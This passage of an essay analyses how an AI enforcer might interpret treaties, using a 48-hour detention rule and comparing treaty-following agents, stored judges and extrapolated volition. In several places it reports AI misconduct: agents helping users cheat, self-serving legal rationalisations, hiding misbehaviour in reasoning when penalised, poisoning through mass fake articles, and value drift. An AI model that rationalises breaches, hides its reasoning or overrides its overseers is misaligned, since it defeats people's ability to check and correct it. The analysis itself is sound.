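Eight countries abstained from the vote on the Declaration: the Soviet Union, Byelorussia, Ukraine, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The study site Abhipedia attributes this to a fear that the Declaration's moral appeal would endanger their domestic laws. If so, some governments would not support even a document that no court could enforce. The governments that voted for it could avoid the question "why" because nobody had to apply the text to hard cases. An enforcer that applied the text according to its purpose would have to ask that question constantly.

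### One article, two purposes

Article 19 of the Declaration gives everyone the right to freedom of opinion and expression, including the right to spread ideas "through any media". A liberal government might accept this because it believes each person has a natural claim to speak without state interference. The Soviet constitution of 1936 had a different rationale, guaranteeing free speech "in conformity with the interests of the working people" and promising them printing presses and paper. The Soviet Union abstained from the vote on the Declaration in 1948, but in 1973 it ratified a binding covenant with a similar article, so governments eventually accepted much the same words for both reasons.

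Taking each rationale as its supporters stated it, and ignoring what the Soviet government actually did to its critics, an enforcer would decide these invented cases differently:

| What the state does | If the purpose is individual liberty | If the purpose is the working people's interests |
|---|---|---|
| Closes a landowner's newspaper that campaigns against land reform | Breach | No breach |
| Leaves every press in private hands, so that farm labourers cannot afford to print anything | No breach | Breach |
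| Jails a factory worker for revealing that his manager steals | Breach | Breach |

Each rationale forbids something that the other allows, so neither is simply more lenient, and the words of Article 19 alone do not rule out either. To decide about the newspaper, Hercules would have to choose the rationale that puts Article 19 in the better light. A liberal and a Soviet lawyer might choose different rationales, and each would think the choice obvious.

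Dworkin could fairly reply that disagreement about a question doesn't prove that it has no right answer. He later argued that values such as justice and fairness ultimately support one another, and perhaps a superintelligence could show that he was right. But then the enforcer would avoid strong discretion only by holding some parties to a moral theory they had never accepted. The wording of the agreement had allowed them to sign without accepting it.

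Sunstein wants judges to stay closer to decided cases. As Caputo explains, he distrusts reasoning from grand principles and uses Buck v Bell, the 1927 decision in which the American Supreme Court allowed forced sterilisation, as a warning. The opinion relied on the general public welfare without testing that idea against narrower principles from comparable cases. An enforcer that followed Sunstein would punish the jailing of the factory worker, which is a breach on both rationales, and compare new cases with it. But Sunstein concedes that analogies depend on a theory of which similarities matter, and the enforcer would need such a theory to decide whether closing a newspaper resembles jailing a worker. His method therefore reduces the enforcer's discretion without removing it.

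The 48-hour rule has the same problem in some cases. Its parties want an independent check on detention, but one may mean independent of the police and another independent of the government, so they would disagree about whether a judge who takes instructions from the ruling party satisfies the rule. The re-arrests at the gate are easier to decide, because the enforcer needs only the principle that states should not evade their promises. Rivals can share that principle even if they disagree about why liberty matters.

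### A correct answer and a say

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, would object to Hercules even if he were always right. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron argued that reasonable people disagree about rights as they do about other political questions. They can't settle who should decide by choosing whoever gets the best results, because they disagree about which results are best. They can still respect one another by giving each person an equal say. A court that overrules an elected legislature denies citizens that respect, even when its decision is correct.

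The members of a large assembly vote for a bill with different aims and often agree only on its text. Waldron saw this as a reason to take the text seriously and to be suspicious of a single "intention" behind it. The same reasoning applies to 48 governments that vote for a declaration.

Waldron's argument does not apply neatly to states. He was concerned with the equality of persons in a working democracy, and a government that jails dissidents can hardly claim to speak for them. A state that signs a treaty has also already had a say, and might have used it to choose a purposive enforcer. But his argument does show that a correct answer would not make up for losing that say. If the parties never settled whether Article 19 protects the landowner's newspaper, his argument supports sending the question back to them, however good the enforcer's answer would be.

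### Fallible judges

Another defence of literalism depends on judges' limitations. Adrian Vermeule of Harvard argued in *Judging under Uncertainty* (2006) that theorists ask how an ideal judge would interpret a law when they should ask which method would work best for actual judges, who have little time and limited information. He recommended that judges follow clear texts closely and defer to government agencies on unclear ones. A judge who looks for purposes will correct some bad results but will also misread some laws that were perfectly clear. (Vermeule has since defended a more principle-based approach in *Common Good Constitutionalism*, which Caputo describes as an attempt to revive a kind of interpretivism, Dworkin's school.)

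In another invented example, the words and the purpose lead to different results in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a decision counts as an error if it defeats the purpose. A literal judge gets those 100 wrong and the other 900 right. A fallible purposive judge gets half of the 100 right, but he misjudges the purpose and decides wrongly in 10% of the other 900. He makes 50 + 90 = 140 errors, so literalism is better. A superior interpreter who gets 90 of the 100 right and errs in only 1% of the other 900 makes 10 + 9 = 19 errors.

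More generally, let *d* be the share of cases in which words and purpose diverge, *r* the fraction of these that the purposive interpreter gets right, and *e* the fraction of the other cases that it gets wrong. Purposive application produces fewer errors if

*d* × *r* > (1 − *d*) × *e*.

A more competent interpreter has a higher *r* and a lower *e*, which weakens Vermeule's argument for literalism. The argument keeps some force because counting errors requires an agreed purpose, and there is none in the case of the landowner's newspaper. A highly competent system might also pursue an aim of its own, and it could do more damage the more skilled it was.

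### What remains once the enforcer is competent

Some reasons for applying a rule literally hold even if the interpreter makes no mistakes. One is notice, because people need to know what a rule requires before they act. A police sergeant needs to know this before he locks the cell, and even a brilliant ruling six months later comes too late to help him. He can easily learn what the rule requires from a clear text.

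An AI enforcer could also give notice in a way no human court can, by answering questions in advance. The sergeant could describe the flood and receive a binding answer within seconds. But the answer would have to remain valid, which is hard to reconcile with a "living instrument" like the European Convention. Governments could also use the service to look for loopholes, by asking whether they may re-arrest a prisoner after one day, or two, or three. Giving them a number would create a new limit to exploit, but giving only a principle would leave the sergeant less sure of what is allowed.

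Caputo discusses a proposal by researchers at the University of Washington that might help, which is to guide AI systems with a collection of cases. Developers often train these systems on written principles, but words like "fair" make it hard to predict how the principles will be applied. The researchers asked legal experts which facts mattered in some real legal questions, used a language model to vary those facts, and had members of the public judge an AI's responses. Nobody had trained a model this way when Caputo first drafted his essay in 2024. Negotiators could do something similar by deciding a few hundred versions of the flood, with and without a boat or a working telephone, and attaching their decisions to the treaty.

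The second reason is consent. An enforcer cannot show that a state agreed to something just by reasoning well. This supports treating the text as a limit, as the Vienna rules do. It is a weaker reason to ignore the declared purpose, because the parties consented to the preamble too. An annex of decided cases would extend their consent to situations that the main text leaves open.

Checkability is the hardest of the three to replace. Anyone with the arrest log and a clock can check a literal ruling that 70 hours exceeds 48. An outsider checking whether the enforcer has found the best justification of a whole treaty would have to repeat reasoning that no human can match. A second superintelligent interpreter could review the ruling, but agreement between the two might only mean that their developers had trained them alike, and if they disagreed, the parties would have to choose between them.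 States could limit their exposure to rulings they cannot check by reserving the heaviest sanctions for breaches that their own officials can verify, such as the six-week detentions, which are unlawful under the treaty's wording and under any rationale a party would state in public.

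## Two designs for an AI that interprets agreements

The designers of an AI enforcer would have to decide where it gets its understanding of an agreement and who can correct that understanding. Two published designs take opposite approaches. In *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, each state runs its own agents, and every agent interprets the treaty before acting. In *AGI and Lock-in*, a central interpreter decides unclear cases for everyone.

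### Agents that refuse

An AI agent can carry out a task by itself from instructions in ordinary language. *Treaty-Following AI* starts from a worry about agents that are loyal to a government and indifferent to law, which it calls "henchmen". Unlike a human official, a henchman would not refuse an unlawful order, leak it to the press, or worry about prosecution abroad. The article cites experiments in which machines complied far more often than humans when people asked them to cheat on their behalf. Using henchmen would hurt even an honest government, because its rivals could not tell whether it had ordered a breach or an agent had committed one unprompted.

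A treaty-following agent would serve its state loyally but refuse any act that breached a designated treaty. It would enforce the treaty only by refusing, not by imposing penalties. If such an agent ran a prison's locks and records, and a minister told it to keep a dissident for six weeks, it would refuse to hold her beyond 48 hours, but a guard with a key could still keep her there. The design therefore constrains a government only to the extent that such agents do the government's work. It is also meant mainly for new treaties about advanced AI, with human rights treaties as a possible extension, so the 48-hour rule is slightly outside its main purpose.

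One way to build the agent is to have it write out its reasoning before it acts:

1. It looks for anything in its instructions or its plan that might breach the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and works through the plausible interpretations.
3. If the text leaves doubt, it consults other international law or a tribunal's rulings, and ranks the interpretations.
4. It estimates how likely the act is to be a breach and compares this with a limit of "acceptable legal risk".
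5. It refuses if the risk is above the limit, and otherwise goes ahead.

Doing all this before every act would use too much computing power. Agents might instead rely on rules of thumb, as people do when they stay within the law without calling a lawyer. They might also look up how other agents dealt with similar cases.

The limit in step 4 already lets some breaches through. Suppose the parties set it at 10%, and a state's agents perform 1,000 acts in a year that each have a 9% chance of being a breach. Every act passes, and about 90 of them are breaches. A limit of zero would be unworkable, because an agent could do almost nothing under a vaguely worded clause. At least the parties can write the limit into the treaty, so that it is the same for all of them.

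### Why the purpose belongs in the text

By default, the agents would apply the Vienna rules, which set out how to interpret a treaty but not who may interpret it. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that a machine could still be an interpreter even if it lacked the inner honesty that good faith might require. That lack would make the good-faith rule harder for it to apply, but would not disqualify it. The agent's interpretation would guide its own conduct and would not bind anyone else.

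The article urges negotiators to state the treaty's aims clearly and at length. A text that lists constraints without reasons gives the agent only a proxy for what the parties wanted, and a capable agent may satisfy the proxy while defeating the aim. Under a 48-hour rule with no preamble, an agent told to keep a suspect off the streets for a month might well come up with the re-arrest at the gate on its own. If the treaty includes the preamble, the principle of effectiveness gives the agent a reason to reject that plan.

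Negotiators could also write a far more detailed treaty than usual, since an agent can read a very long one in moments. They could add provisions for individual prisons, or list the tricks they have thought of. But governments are often short of time or can agree only on generalities, and a longer text has more provisions that can contradict each other.

Applying some of the Vienna rules takes a lot of research. Drafting records are scattered across conference archives, and those for nearly all Council of Europe agreements are closed. An agent required to consider other relevant rules of international law could have to read thousands of documents. One suggestion is that the agent consult one other area of law at a time and stop when it finds guidance. This would save effort, but the answer might then depend on which area the agent consulted first. An agent that started with human rights law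 could reach a different view of the re-arrests from one that started with the law on police cooperation.

### Forged practice and hidden reasons

An agent that learns about state practice from the internet is easy to deceive. In 2025, researchers found that the Pravda network, a collection of websites and social media accounts, was publishing as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false stories at least 33% of the time. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that a government could do the same with legal evidence, filling the web with false reports that every party had been holding subversives for six weeks and that nobody minded. Under the Vienna rules, genuine practice of that kind might affect what the treaty means. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, quoted in the article, fear that a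 model's view of international law may depend more on the volume of material than on who produced it.

The parties could protect their agents by letting them use only authenticated records. They could also count the agents' own conduct as practice. Each agent might record tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year, which would be hard to outweigh with forgeries. However, if agents learned from one another's decisions, later agents could cite an early mistake as established practice. A decision no minister has seen also probably does not express a government's view of the law.

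Posner's doubt about whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones applies to these agents too. Deeks and Hollis asked language models about customary international law, which depends on what states do and on what they believe the law requires. The models described the correct method and gave plausible answers. But when the researchers pressed them on how they had reached those answers, they found that the models had run a general literature search, including sources such as reports by non-profit groups. Training can make a model's stated reasons even less reliable. In other experiments, developers penalised models for considering misbehaviour in their written reasoning, and the models learned to hide those thoughts.

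On some complex problems, a model's written reasoning has to be honest because a false step would spoil the result. According to the article, law probably doesn't work this way, since a fudged premise often makes a legal conclusion easier to reach.

A practical reply is that governments could test the agents on many cases until everyone accepted the results, whatever the reasons behind them. We can't read a human judge's mind either, and we trust judges largely because they are consistent. The article's answer is that a human judge probably shares the concepts of the people who drafted the law, whereas a machine may not. That difference might stay hidden through a thousand tests on ordinary police cells and then matter a great deal in the first case unlike any of them.

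### The best reading and a defensible one

Some terms will remain open to interpretation even if the evidence is genuine and the reasoning honest. A neutral judge then looks for the best reading of the treaty, while a foreign ministry's lawyer looks for a defensible one that suits his government. *Treaty-Following AI* says states would be unlikely to deploy agents that gave no weight to their interests when choosing between defensible readings. It acknowledges that different states' agents might therefore act differently under the same wording, and suggests that the parties might overlook minor differences "as the price of doing business".

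The design would build in this slack. Suppose a neutral panel would see a 70% chance that the re-arrests at the gate breach the 48-hour rule. An impartial agent that acts only when the chance of a breach is below 10% would refuse to carry them out. A partisan agent with the same limit only has to find an argument that brings its own estimate below 10%. It might decide that "hold" means an unbroken stay in a cell. Models trained to please their users also tend to favour convenient facts as well as convenient readings of the law, so it might implausibly assume that the police find fresh evidence every two days.

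A government could also divide the work among several agents, so that one logs the release, another issues the new warrant and a third assigns the cell. Each may conclude that its own act is lawful, even if all three can see that the outcome is unlawful. An agent could also argue that the treaty does not apply to it, since only states are parties. Negotiators can answer that argument by naming the agents in the text, but they cannot foresee every such argument.

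This does little to help a government that simply holds dissidents for six weeks. But governments regain leeway if they defeat the agreement's purpose more carefully, through conduct that its words might allow.

It would also return unevenly, because a state with a more capable agent could find more readings to defend and better disguise the weak steps in them. The article warns that a sufficiently skilled legal reasoner might make flawed rationalisations "functionally undetectable". The judges in Suttle and Lillis's experiment at least heard from both sides, whereas a treaty-following agent that decides whether its own state may re-arrest a prisoner hears from only one. Under the WTO's anti-dumping clause, an outside panel decided whether a government's reading was permissible, but here each state's agent would decide that itself.

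The parties could reduce the problem by replacing some of the Vienna rules with special rules for the agents. They could define "hold", or restrict the evidence of practice to an agreed archive. They could also set up a tribunal of human judges whose rulings every agent had to follow. Bajgar and Horenovsky, in a proposal for AI systems aligned with human rights law, likewise want a court or an international agency to settle disputes. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests the tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases before they arise. An agent would then have to predict how the tribunal would rule, which leaves it much less freedom to choose an interpretation than asking what a lawyer could defend.

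But a tribunal can correct a favourable reading only if someone brings the case, and a rival may never learn that another state's agents relied on one. Regular audits might help. The article proposes connecting all the agents to a certified server, which could compare a random sample of their legal judgments with those of an independent AI system. States would also need to know that a rival wasn't running unconstrained agents in a hidden data centre. According to the article, this would be difficult to conceal on a large scale. A tribunal could also move away from what the parties wanted, and the article cites the dispute over the WTO's Appellate Body as a warning.

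### Judges restarted from a stored copy

The design in *AGI and Lock-in* avoids conflicting readings by having one AI do the interpreting. The institution's other AI systems can have an imperfect grasp of its values, as long as they can predict roughly what the interpreter would say, want to act on it, and ask when they are unsure. Supervisors can test these predictions against the interpreter's actual answers, which is easier than testing whether thousands of systems have each understood a complicated set of values. If a case could reasonably go either way, the interpreter picks one answer and everyone follows it. The weakness of this design is that a fault in the interpreter affects everything. The proposed remedy is to have several interpreters settle their differences before anyone acts on a ruling.

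The interpreter must also stay the same over time. Computers can store data for very long periods with practically no errors, but a mind learns as it works, and learning sometimes changes people's values. An enforcer that has read a million police reports might come to see detention as the police do. The design therefore stores the goal as one or more minds, which could be detailed computer emulations of human brains or AI systems that have studied the agreement. When an unclear case comes up, the institution starts a judge from the unchanged copy, tells it what it needs to know and asks for a ruling. For the next case, it starts a new judge from the same copy.

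Aristotle's judge had to imagine what the absent lawgiver would have said, but this institution could emulate the negotiators and ask them. However, an emulated negotiator would also remember his government's private expectations, and a panel of negotiators from rival states might resume the negotiation. An AI system that had studied only the text and its public record would be safer.

A restarted judge still has to learn about the world. A judge stored before anyone held court hearings by video must find out what they are before deciding whether they count. If its view of the treaty then changes, the institution has to work out whether the judge has responded properly to a new fact or has drifted from its original values. The paper offers three signs of drift:

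- The judge's conclusion contradicts the stated values so clearly that any sensible listener would notice.
- A less-informed copy hears a short, accurate summary of what the judge now wants, and is confident that the judge has abandoned a rule it never wanted broken.
- The conclusion depends on something that the copies themselves consider irrelevant, such as the order in which they heard the arguments.

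Suppose a judge spends months reading about terrorism and comes to favour six-week detentions. A fresh copy of the judge that heard only this conclusion would probably raise the alarm, without reading the arguments that changed the judge's mind. But the fresh copy would react in much the same way to a real moral discovery. Many judges of 1800 would have been just as alarmed to hear that a later version of themselves supported interracial marriage.

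The institution starts many copies for an important case and briefs them in different orders to detect whether the order affects their conclusions. In the flood case, some would hear first about the water and others about the prisoner's 70 hours in a cell. The copies could then compare and discuss their conclusions, and advise on how to brief further copies. A majority vote also reduces random errors. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies is wrong 2.8% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 0.03%. But copies' errors are often not independent. If the original mind believed that a party official counts as a "judge", all eleven copies would believe it and vote the same way.

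The copies might disagree about some cases however long they talked. The institution could then choose an option that was second-best but clearly not disastrous, and use simple AI systems to keep the troublesome argument away from its judges in future. A very cautious institution could stop philosophical inquiry. It could even halt technological and social change so that no case arose that its founders had not considered. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that values which would prove incoherent on reflection might remain stable if nobody was allowed to reflect. It presents this as feasible but expresses the hope that few institutions would want it. Such measures would be absurd as a way to protect a rule about police cells, and states that asked for a treaty to be enforced would not have agreed to them.

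The stored judges give every state the same ruling, even a century later, but they don't give the parties alive by then a say. If all of those parties came to think that 48 hours was too long and 24 was right, the judges would still wake up believing that 48 was right. The Strasbourg court could find that birching had become "degrading" because European standards had changed, but a judge stored in 1950 would apply the standards of 1950 to every case.

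According to *AGI and Lock-in*, an institution could resist every kind of change except a few that its founders endorsed, such as the result of a vote. The parties could then vote to override a ruling, but if the vote had to be unanimous, any government that liked the ruling could block the override.

### What people would want if they knew more

An older proposal, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), gives the text much less authority than either design does. Yudkowsky was writing about what a superintelligence should do for humanity as a whole, not about treaties, and he did not trust its programmers to write down the right principles.

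Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Handing over box A satisfies Fred's decision, but Fred would have chosen box B if he had known the facts, and Yudkowsky calls that choice Fred's *volition*. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree.

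The essay uses "distance" to measure how far such an extrapolation goes from the actual decision, which it calls "ground zero". A conclusion is at a short distance if someone would readily accept it once they heard the explanation, at a medium distance if accepting it would require long education and argument, and at a long distance if their present self would not understand it at all. For the parties to the 48-hour rule, the text is ground zero. Excusing the flooded police is probably a short distance away. Cutting the limit to an hour might be a medium distance away, and at a long distance the enforcer might abolish prisons for reasons that no living minister could understand.

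Yudkowsky adds safeguards. The AI should need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it, and should trust distant extrapolations less when they recommend action than when they warn against it. Unlike Hercules, who would always have reached a verdict, the AI should not guess if people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down.

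Rival states might find it easier to agree on this proposal than on a text. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over an AI's starting values, so he asked himself what advice he would give to terrorists who were building an AI, and resolved to follow it himself. That advice was to include everybody and not to build their own doctrine into it.

But the procedure consults people rather than governments. Ministers who hold dissidents for six weeks would count for no more than the dissidents, so they seem to have little reason to sign. The dissidents would have no guarantee either, because a treaty right would survive only if people's improved selves still supported it. Yudkowsky declined to include a bill of rights because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also admitted that an extrapolated 80% of humanity might vote to exclude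 the other 20%.

He also thought humans should not treat one another this way. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision should stand, because people are too unreliable at guessing what others would want and too fond of interfering. He thought an AI called for different precautions. But a government would probably want the human standard applied to a machine that its rivals had helped to build.

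LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the procedure: it would be extremely difficult to implement, and human values may not converge. It adds that Yudkowsky considered the idea obsolete almost as soon as he published it. In his own text, Yudkowsky explains that he had come to see the procedure as a way to ask people what kind of system they wanted, which might be something else entirely. He thought he had confused this with describing a good world to live in.

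### An uploaded prisoner

A case that nobody foresaw shows the differences. Suppose that, long after the parties signed the 48-hour rule, engineers learn to emulate a human brain on a computer. A dissident has herself uploaded and campaigns against her government from a server. The police seize the server, leave her running alone at 1,000 times human speed, and connect her to a judge after 40 hours. They have complied by the clock, but she has experienced a wait of 40,000 hours, or more than four and a half years.

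The rule forbids states to hold "anyone" for more than 48 hours, but it does not specify whether an upload counts as anyone or whose hours count. On the best reading under the Vienna rules, she is probably protected, because otherwise a state could lock up any uploaded critic without the independent check that the preamble calls for. The time limit leaves less room for interpretation, because "hours" ordinarily means hours on a clock, and if it meant hers, the limit would run out in under three minutes. An impartial treaty-following agent would therefore insist on the hearing but might have to accept the 40 hours.

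The detaining government's agent could defend a much harsher reading. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that current law everywhere treats AI systems as objects, and the agent could argue that an upload is also an object, so she needs no hearing. An agent in a country with many uploaded voters would be unlikely to adopt that reading. The same sentence would then protect uploads in one country but not in the other until a tribunal or the parties settled the question.

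Stored judges would give one answer for every state. Some copies would first hear what four years alone had been like for the prisoner, and others would first hear how the server works. If the order changed their verdicts, the institution might choose a cautious rule, such as making the police slow every uploaded prisoner to human speed until the hearing. If the judges were emulated people themselves, they would not be entirely disinterested, because the institution would be starting, questioning and resetting them without any hearing of their own. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that doing this to human minds would raise severe ethical problems. A ruling in the prisoner's favour might oblige the institution to stop using these judges.

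An AI that followed humanity's extrapolated volition would give little weight to whether the police had kept to the treaty. It would work out what people would want if they fully understood her four and a half years, and if they strongly agreed that nobody should go through that, the AI would prevent it. She might not be one of the people whose wishes it extrapolated. Yudkowsky would start from the humans alive at the time and let their extrapolated majority decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees, the example he gave.

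| | Treaty-following agents | Stored judges | Extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the reasons? | The agent's own state, and the others if the treaty opens the records | The institution's supervisors, and the parties if the founders arranged it | Probably nobody |
| Who can override a decision? | The parties together, or their tribunal | Nobody, unless the founders allowed a vote | Before the start, someone with an off switch; later, the public, once it is wise enough to vote directly |
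| What happens when the parties disagree? | Each state's agents may follow a reading that suits it until a tribunal rules | The judges' ruling applies to all | The AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree |

Yudkowsky guessed that if the AI argued with people, or even displayed its reasoning, it would harm them by discouraging them from working out their own views. That may be a fair concern about a guardian of humanity's future, but an enforcer that hid its reasoning would be intolerable. A government facing sanctions has to know why, and other governments need to know too, so they can judge whether the enforcer has gone wrong. Yudkowsky also considered an off switch, a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI began its work and answer only yes or no. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. His reason was that programmers who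 could adjust the outcome would be taking over the world. States could not use such a switch to correct a single ruling about a prisoner.

The parties to a treaty could wake several copies of the stored judges as witnesses, ask them what the negotiators had meant the 48-hour rule to achieve, and leave the decision about uploads to a tribunal of living people. The copies' testimony would be far better evidence than old conference minutes, and it would make a self-serving reading harder to defend in public. The tribunal could still disregard it, perhaps because standards had improved since the copies were made, or because the governments that appointed its members had uploaded critics of their own.
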